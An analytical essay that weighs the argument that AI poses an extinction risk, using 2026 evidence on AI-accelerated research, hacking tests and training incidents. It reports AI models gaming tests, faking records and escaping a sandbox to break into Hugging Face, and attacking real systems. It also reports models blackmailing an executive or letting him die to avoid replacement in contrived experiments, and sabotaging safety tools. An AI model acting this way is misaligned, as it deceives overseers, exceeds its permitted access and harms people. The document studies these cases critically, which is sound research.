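Business speakers often prefer the shorter argument that a smarter species displaces a less smart one and that AI will be the smarter species. OpenAI's Sam Altman has used a version of it, writing that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets the reasoning out in steps: humans control the world because of their superior cognitive abilities, and have driven other animals extinct; if something with better abilities appears, humans will lose control in turn; and AI will have those better abilities.

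Part of the comparison is sound. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide. When people and animals want the same land, people usually get it, and a developer can drain a marsh without any ill will toward the frogs. The comparison also explains why an off switch might not be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom AI Impacts quotes, asked why chimpanzees haven't flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be better at this than humans.

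The premise that smarter beings dominate less smart ones fails as a general law. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths and have never dominated them. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees have never controlled the fate of mice either, and that a lone, untaught human would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power may come mostly from culture, the knowledge that people store and pass on. This is a fair objection to the word "smarter", but it offers little reassurance about AI, because computers can copy knowledge to one another much more easily than brains can.

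*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives another objection, that powerful countries don't generally wipe out weaker ones, and most colonies eventually became independent. But empires usually wanted the labour and trade of the people they ruled. An AI that could run its own factories might not want human labour or trade.

The biggest difference is that people make AI. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, but labs choose what a model learns from, reward some behaviour and discard versions they dislike. They can test a copy in thousands of simulated emergencies before releasing it. Animals evolved an instinct for self-preservation because those that had it survived. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, argues that whether an AI has that instinct depends on how people design it. Dogs may be a better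 comparison than chimpanzees, since people bred them from wolves by keeping the tame ones, though nobody has bred an animal smarter than people.

Defenders of the comparison reply that people can choose the process without choosing the result. Evolution, for example, selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans still invented contraception. Carlsmith accepts that people will control much of how AI develops, but treats whether that control will be good enough as a separate question. A wolf doesn't know that anyone is breeding it, whereas an AI that understood its situation might behave well in tests and differently after release, which Bales and colleagues discuss as "deceptive alignment". Any flaw the tests missed would also be present in every copy of the AI in use.

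This reply argues for the danger with claims about how training works, which are evidence about premise 2 and don't depend on the comparison with animals. By itself, the comparison supports only the part of the argument about power, that a less capable species is in a weak position if a more capable one turns against it. It gives no reason to think an AI would turn against us. Carlsmith likes the comparison as a quick way to explain the worry, but his own two-line version ends with "That's scary", and the comparison can't support much more than that.

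### Common errors

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say that the meaning of "smarter" changes partway through the standard argument for extinction risk, a charge they put to critics online in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* When people predict that superintelligence would escape human control, they mean a general intelligence like ours, which on this account includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals. When they add that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), they mean only skill at finding means to an end. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion about extinction doesn't follow from them.

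One critic answered that an agent can understand a moral reason without being moved by it. Bales and colleagues add that many people in history have threatened whole populations without first rethinking their aims. The charge does succeed against any version of the argument that leaves "intelligence" undefined. Carlsmith avoids it by using "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. A reader can do the same by replacing "smarter" with a list of abilities, then checking that every premise still looks true with that list. The choice of abilities matters, because a calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic but poses no threat.

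"Goal" is similarly ambiguous. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a range from a thermostat to a system that would buy research, influence the local culture and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Customers will pay for AI that gets things done, so it is easy to argue that future systems will have goals in some sense. But a system could plan and forecast to make Walmart more profitable without ever considering taking over the world to do it. Someone who shows only that AI will have goals of that modest kind, and then assumes it will pursue them by any means, has left most of premise 3 unsupported.

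The shift from "could" to "will" is easier to spot. Jensen's sentence moves from what people "can" create to what their creation "will" do. In Müller and Cannon's version of the argument, a superintelligence "would be out of human control". A critic objected that most worried researchers think only that it could be. The reply conceded that the argument might then have "a different shape". Premises that use "could" support only the conclusion that extinction could happen.

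Even if each premise could be true, it may be impossible for all of them to be true together. A die could land on one or on six, but not on both in one roll. Companies could build AI that nobody understands, and armies could put AI in charge of their weapons, but the armies might refuse because nobody understands it. This is why Carlsmith states each premise on the condition that the earlier ones are true.

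Misuse of AI doesn't support premise 2, though people also offer it as evidence. When a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus, the intention is the terrorist's. *Oppenheimer, Inc* (Galloway, 2026) quotes Hinton separating the short-term risks, which mainly come from people misusing AI, from the longer-term problem of "these things taking over". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) provides a useful check. It sorts the ways AI could lead to everyone's death by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself.

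Misuse can still be evidence for other premises. The cyberattack that hackers carried out with Anthropic's model is evidence about what AI can do (premise 1) and how well people can defend themselves against it (premise 4). Some cases are mixed. Bales and colleagues note that someone might deliberately give an AI the goal of seeking power. That would start as misuse, and premise 2 would be false because the maker intended the goal, but people would still have to stop the AI.

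## First premise: AI capable enough to threaten humanity

"Capable enough" can mean that an AI beats people at tests, that it can do weeks of real work without help, or that it has the skill to take power from people and keep it. The extinction argument depends on the third meaning. An AI could top every exam and still be bad at running a project, or run projects well and still be no match for governments and armies. Taking power would require money, computers and influence over people, and keeping it would require someone or something to run the power stations and replace broken chips.

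An AI wouldn't have to be better than people at everything to threaten humanity, so it could do poorly at graphic design and still be capable enough. Nor would a perfect score in mathematics be enough to establish the premise.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good described how such an AI could arise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

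Jaan Tallinn warns of the same loop, but in his version it starts earlier. The Express Tribune reports him as saying that AI systems are increasingly able to help develop more advanced models. The loop can therefore begin with AI that is only a useful assistant.

Good's reasoning has a gap, though, because every machine could design a better one while each improvement took longer than the last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three stages where this slowdown could happen. A more capable model supplies more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort (though experiments also need chips), and the greater effort produces a more capable model.

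Suppose AI does all the research at a lab, the number of chips stays fixed, and the first doubling of the software's efficiency takes 12 months. The lab can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which multiplies the speed of research by *m*. But the next doubling takes *d* times as much work, because easy ideas run out. Each doubling therefore takes *d/m* times as long as the one before it, so progress speeds up if *m* is greater than *d*.

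| Extra work per doubling (*d*) | Gain in research speed (*m*) | *d/m* | Months for each of the first five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.07 | 12, 12.9, 13.8, 14.8, 15.8 |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take less than four years if *d/m* is 0.75, ten years if it is 1, and 113 years if it is 1.5. At 0.75, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 48 months, so *d* or *m* would have to change before then.

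Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in the top and bottom rows, but in the bottom row, twice as many AI researchers get only 40% more done because they have to wait for chips. That is enough to make progress gradually slow down instead of accelerating. Even then, progress could speed up sharply at first, since Davidson expects that automating AI research would make it much faster whether or not it kept accelerating.

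### Signs of a speed-up in 2026

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

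Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

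Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it didn't want confidential information to help other AI developers. The public evidence is weaker. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with one of its models, and the company counted eight times as much new code, but METR (2026) had warned in July that neither figure translates easily into faster research.

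The speed-up METR measured may have another explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models had no such jump until late 2025, so METR may have measured the effect of the same change in training, a year later. In that case, the speed-up was a one-time gain and doesn't imply that another will follow. METR's staff saw internal data that nostalgebraist hadn't, which is a reason to give their reading more weight, but the public has to take that reading on trust.

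Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation from the number puts superintelligence less than a year away if the acceleration compounds. That condition amounts to assuming that *d/m* stays below 1. Davidson read the same assessment and now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than he did before, but writes that it "could still go either way".

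A different kind of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) as a possible basis for shared safety limits, although they show competitors where the company stands. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses them for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the effective number of options a model chooses between for the next piece of text had been shrinking by 2% a year and is now shrinking by 14%.

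This refutes the popular claim that pretraining had hit a wall, as Raschka (2026) observes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, but it is much weaker evidence about self-improvement. The timing fits gw's (2026) argument in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available.

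Loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss despite nearly three years of progress between them. Most of that progress came from later training, mainly reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage, as Anthropic's chief scientist points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In 2026, by contrast, loss has broken its trend while two capability indexes have not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) (roughly, "METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

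### Long work without help

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model may finish them much sooner, and the figure doesn't mean it can work alone for two hours. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

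The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which probably describes the faster recent trend. By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and in January it had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. The tasks are also unusually tidy, mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

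*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update from METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. If AI can write the code for any experiment but can't tell which experiments are worth running, human judgement limits Tallinn's loop and *m* stays low.

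The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance work that clients paid for. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, gave agents the same briefs and files as the original freelancers, and had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 met it on 1.7%. Those agents are more than a year old, so the results are a baseline for comparison and weak evidence about today's models.

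Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported this as a major finding about those models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard either.

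Epoch's averages slightly understate progress because Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test once a model could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that called for judgement.

Investing also depends on judgement, and Greg Jensen, who runs Bridgewater's internal AI lab, has seen AI's progress there at first hand. He is also responsible for the firm's Pure Alpha strategy, which combines AI models with human investors. According to Eastmoney, he said that in two and a half years AI has almost caught up with the system of human intuition that Bridgewater built over decades. The humans still carry more weight and perform better, but Jensen thinks that within a few years AI may clearly outperform all of Bridgewater's investors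 put together.

Jensen's account is useful because it comes from outside the labs and concerns decisions made with real money. However, he gave no returns that anyone could check, and his own team built the system he describes. Investors also eventually learn from the market whether a decision was right. Training works best where results can be scored, so progress in investing may not extend to judgements that nobody can score, such as whether a research programme is worth starting.

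### Skills that bring power

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can break into a secured company network, a skill closer to what the premise requires. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated network that its builders designed to be secure, with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports.

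The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company with a security team would be harder to break into. Even so, in a few model generations, AI has gone from never succeeding to succeeding almost every time at a task that gives an attacker direct control over other people's computers.

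Breaking into one company takes far less capability than overpowering humanity. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low with the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nothing published since then shows a model that could take power from a government and hold it. Premise 1 is therefore a prediction about later models, and how soon they arrive depends heavily on the loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

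### The case against an explosion

David Thorstad disputes premise 1 in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that decades of accelerating growth in intelligence would be extraordinary, so people who predict it need much better evidence than they have offered. He also argues that growth would slow because researchers use up the easy ideas first, any process with several necessary parts is limited by the slowest one, and energy and materials eventually run short. He points to fields such as chess and weather forecasting, where computing power grew exponentially but performance improved at a roughly steady pace.

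Ideas can get steadily harder to find without stopping an explosion. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over some 20 doublings, that is about 15% more work each time, or a *d* of 1.15. If the number of AI researchers doubled with each step and they all worked at full speed, progress would still accelerate sharply. Ideas may get harder to find much faster in AI software than in chips, but the chip example suggests that Thorstad's conclusion depends mostly on bottlenecks.

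The 2026 evidence helps only a little here. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps without extra chips. He finds a moderate view more plausible, that a shortage of compute would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and METR's data don't test that view.

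Thorstad's comparison of inputs with performance also still holds. Whether progress on a capabilities index is "twice as fast" depends on how its designers spaced the scale. IQ scores have the same problem, since nobody can say whether going from 100 to 115 is the same gain as going from 115 to 130. And although Epoch AI found that three of four measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, the fourth, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a straight line.

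None of this would make premise 1 false, because steady progress could reach the same level later without an intelligence explosion. If Thorstad is right about bottlenecks, Tallinn's "next few years" looks much too soon, but a warning with no date, like Jensen's, is largely unaffected.

### The pace of change and the limits of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that better models transform the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from building products that use it and from changing how people work, which happens slowly. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them, which took decades. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to adopt AI at least as slowly.

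AISI's results weaken the case for expecting AI's abilities to improve slowly, at least in hacking. The argument that adoption will be slow holds up better. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that METR's new tests found models weak at open-ended work, and Epoch's experience also fits the argument. But the argument covers only AI that people choose to use, which leaves out two important cases. AI labs are the first users of the models they invent, so there is little delay in the loop itself. And an agent that breaks into a network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, can act there without the network's owner adopting it.

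Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People have gained enormous power through tools and institutions without their brains getting any better, and the cleverest people rarely run countries. Some problems also depend so much on chance that extra intelligence hardly helps. They therefore predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

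Jensen's forecast about investing is a nearby test of that prediction. If AI outperforms all of Bridgewater's investors by a wide margin, the supposed ceiling on forecasting will look much too low. As of September, the human investors were still ahead. AISI's result is stronger evidence against the general claim, because in computer security, skill translates almost directly into control of computer systems. Premise 4 covers how well people defend themselves with AI's help.

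Physical work is the hardest obstacle to overcome. An AI that controlled every computer on Earth would still need someone to mend the power lines, mine the copper and build new chips. It could pay people to do this, or trick them into it, so a lack of robots wouldn't necessarily prevent it from gaining power. But it would depend on those people until machines could replace them, and the software tests of 2026 are almost no help in predicting when that will be. An AI that wanted to keep running would have a practical reason to keep at least some people alive until then.

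## Second premise: AI with goals nobody intended

No lab sets out to build an AI with the wrong goals, so anyone who accepts premise 2 has to explain how one could arise by accident. The usual explanation starts with training, where labs can reward an agent only for what a grader can measure, and that is rarely exactly what they want.

### From a reward to a goal

Suppose a lab wants an agent that repairs software. It collects 1,000 faulty programs and gives the agent a point each time a repaired program passes its tests. The lab uses the tests as a proxy for whether the program works properly, since nobody has time to inspect every repair. In 900 cases the agent can find the fault. In the other 100 the fault is too hard for it, but a flaw in the tests lets a broken program pass.

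An agent that aims to pass tests will score 1,000, while one that aims to write working software will score 900, so training favours the wrong aim. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the problem is older than chatbots. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example from about ten years ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets over and over for points and never finished the race.

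If the lab notices the flawed tests and drops those 100 programs, both agents score 900 out of 900 and behave identically in every training case. The reward now favours neither aim, and the lab can't tell from the scores which agent it has. The difference appears only after release, when a customer hands over a program that nobody could repair as specified. An agent that aims at working software reports the problem, while one that aims at passing tests looks for a way around them.

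Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a real example of this in 2022 with a simple video game. In training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned a different goal that matched the intended one throughout training.

Training might also give an agent a habit rather than a goal. An agent that has only learned to edit the tests when it gets stuck will do nothing unusual where there are no tests it can edit, while an agent with the goal of passing would look for another way to pass. The extinction argument depends on AI having goals, because a habit doesn't adapt when people get in its way.

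### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that we can't count on a very intelligent AI to see that passing a broken test is pointless and correct its own aims. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand ethics better than any philosopher and use that knowledge only to predict when people will object to what it does.

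The reasoning behind the thesis is that intelligence lets an agent predict what its plans will lead to. A clever agent will know if a plan would kill people, but whether it counts that against the plan depends on what it wants.

Some philosophers reply that there are moral truths, and that anyone who fully grasps one is moved to act on it. If so, an AI would become morally better as it became more intelligent. Both claims are controversial, and even if both are right, the AI would have to discover these truths before it did any serious harm. Some combinations of intelligence and goals also can't exist. A mind too simple to have the idea of money can't want money, and an AI whose final goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom's "more or less" allows for such cases.

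A more practical objection is that the orthogonality thesis covers every possible mind, while labs build only a few kinds. Today's models learn their abilities and their grasp of human values from much the same text, and labs then train them on both. The thesis therefore removes one reason to think premise 2 is false, the hope that intelligence alone will correct an AI's goals, but it doesn't show that the premise is true.

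*Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and instructed it to pursue one of eight goals, which formed four opposed pairs. The company's board always wanted the opposite of the model's goal, and a supposed rival that shared the model's goal asked for confidential blueprints. The model leaked them at least occasionally under every goal, so it used the same intelligence for opposite goals. But it leaked them in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. A model's goal evidently affects which methods it will use, which is somewhat reassuring if labs can choose the goal.

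### Jensen's frustrated AI

In Eastmoney's version of the interview, Greg Jensen says that AI models may find ways to deceive their testers because they want to pass the tests. An extremely frustrated AI, he says, might then grow tired of deceiving its trainers and conclude that killing them would also be a solution.

Labs have often seen models cheat on tests and have sometimes seen them falsify the evidence. Nobody has seen an AI become frustrated with its trainers and decide to kill them. The closest finding to frustration comes from a study of an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that a pattern of activity inside the model, which Anthropic's researchers labelled "desperation", rose under pressure and made cheating and blackmail more likely. This link between an internal signal and bad conduct doesn't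 establish that the model felt anything.

Jensen's story works about as well, though, if "frustrated" means that the AI has run out of permitted ways to pass the test, not that it feels anything. A bigger difficulty is that an AI that wants to pass a test needs someone or something to keep scoring it, and testers can't do that if they are dead. For killing to look like a solution, the AI would have to want something beyond passing the test, such as an end to training, or be able to set its own score.

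### Cheating that spreads

The most direct evidence that reward hacking can change a model's wider conduct is in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Claude's development where the cheats worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. According to the article's headline, it hid dangerous intent 70% of the time.

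The sabotage matters more than the cheating because it appeared in work where there was no test to pass, so the model had learned something broader than a trick for scoring points. But the researchers gave the model the cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without their help. They also found a simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it went on cheating but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. One explanation is that a model that breaks rules learns to act like a rule-breaker in general, and that it doesn't learn this when the cheating is allowed.

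### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Its models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may have no solution. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. Some agents found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet through flaws in OpenAI's systems and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Of the exercises mentioned in the messages, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

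OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Their instructions told them to use one particular method for each exercise and warned that any other would fail. The agents found the answers by a forbidden method within hours, then spent days trying to make it look as if they had followed the rules. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

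This closely resembles the software example. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded it. The agents then faced exercises they couldn't solve honestly, and many of them looked for a way around them. OpenAI says only that the earlier rewards "may have contributed", and nobody has yet shown that the model would have behaved properly without them. The agents were also mistaken about the scoring. OpenAI's version never checked which method they had used, so the attack couldn't have earned them any points.

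Early reports were milder. Fortune (2026) wrote in late July that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task, and a Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may well be right, but the investigation contradicted Fortune's account. The agents' chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works, show that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. At least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contain faked entries, all of them small trials. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not a person. The testers deceived in Jensen's story are people, so the incident supports it less well than it first appears to.

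The pursuit of points doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercise, because the results might help the others. Some dropped their exercise to gather passwords and access for the group. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which agents were allowed to work together. If so, it was a second unintended result of training, separate from the cheating.

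A few agents refused, including one that concluded "We should not" after reading the board. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack soon joined it. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable because it often took the agents' side.

### Incidents at Anthropic

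Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems, usually alone and for a simpler reason. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, all during hacking exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

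Anthropic first attributed these incidents to honest confusion, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then restarted the models from points partway through the records and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more willing to admit that it might do harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that it lacked permission. Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. It found no sign of a goal beyond the exercise, and a search of about 481 million records found no other incident as serious.

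The UK's AI Security Institute saw similar conduct when it tested Mythos 5 with the internet deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers less serious cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got at data that required a fee or an access code, and evaded limits on its own web tool. The effects were minimal. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

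The case that drew the most attention is also one of the hardest to describe as an AI pursuing a goal nobody intended. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Sending the tip showed terrible judgement, but the model was doing more or less what it had been told.

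### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* reports the best-known evidence that AI will harm people to achieve its goals. Anthropic had 16 models from several companies manage a fictional firm's email. Each model learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle was about to replace it and was having an affair. In the main version, the instructions also told the model to serve American interests, a goal the firm was abandoning. In another version, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model.

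| Model | Blackmail: replacement and a conflicting assigned goal | Blackmail: replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. Most reports quote the first column, but the second is more relevant to premise 2. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 apparently used blackmail to serve a goal someone had given them. Claude Opus 4 did it nearly as often without such a goal, so at least part of its motive came from training. Its reasons are less clear. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others distrusted Kyle or assumed that replacing them must be bad for the firm.

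Anthropic also built a deadlier version, which is the closest anyone has come to testing the end of Jensen's story. In this fictional scenario, Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can keep its place by cancelling the call to the emergency services and letting him die. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Anthropic calls the set-up "extremely contrived".

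All these models are well over a year old. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic has removed the behaviour from its newer models. But a July 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes four other kinds of failure, with examples such as altering records and hiding a change to code. Training a model not to blackmail evidently doesn't stop it from misbehaving in ways nobody has tested for yet.

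### Less alarming explanations

Many critics accept these observations and deny that they reveal unintended goals.

One explanation is that the models were playing a part. Language models learn from a lot of fiction, and an email account containing an affair, a shutdown at five o'clock and a single way out resembles the start of a thriller. Anthropic partly agrees, and traced Claude's blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. But a model that was playing a part should blackmail at least as often when it thinks it is in a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, and found the opposite. Across 500 runs, the model blackmailed in 55% of the about 107 runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the about 324 where it called the situation a test. This evidence is only suggestive, because what a model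 writes about its beliefs isn't always reliable, as the Mythos 5 incident shows. Even if a model is playing a part, it can still steal real money if it is connected to a real bank.

Another complaint is that the scenarios are rigged. Anthropic's researchers kept rewriting the emails until Claude misbehaved, and they deliberately closed off the honest options. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised the same doubt about a later test, in which Claude defied a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive and helped an employee expose a safety problem. The lead researcher answered that such findings still reveal serious gaps in control. A 96% blackmail rate in a story built to produce blackmail can't be used to forecast how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The results are still informative, because emails written to provoke Claude also provoked most of the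 other companies' models. And nobody designed the Hugging Face test to bring out a break-in, although hacking exercises do encourage an agent to get around obstacles. Escapes also seem to be uncommon. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent internal tests found no model breaking out of the company's own test environment to reach outside systems.

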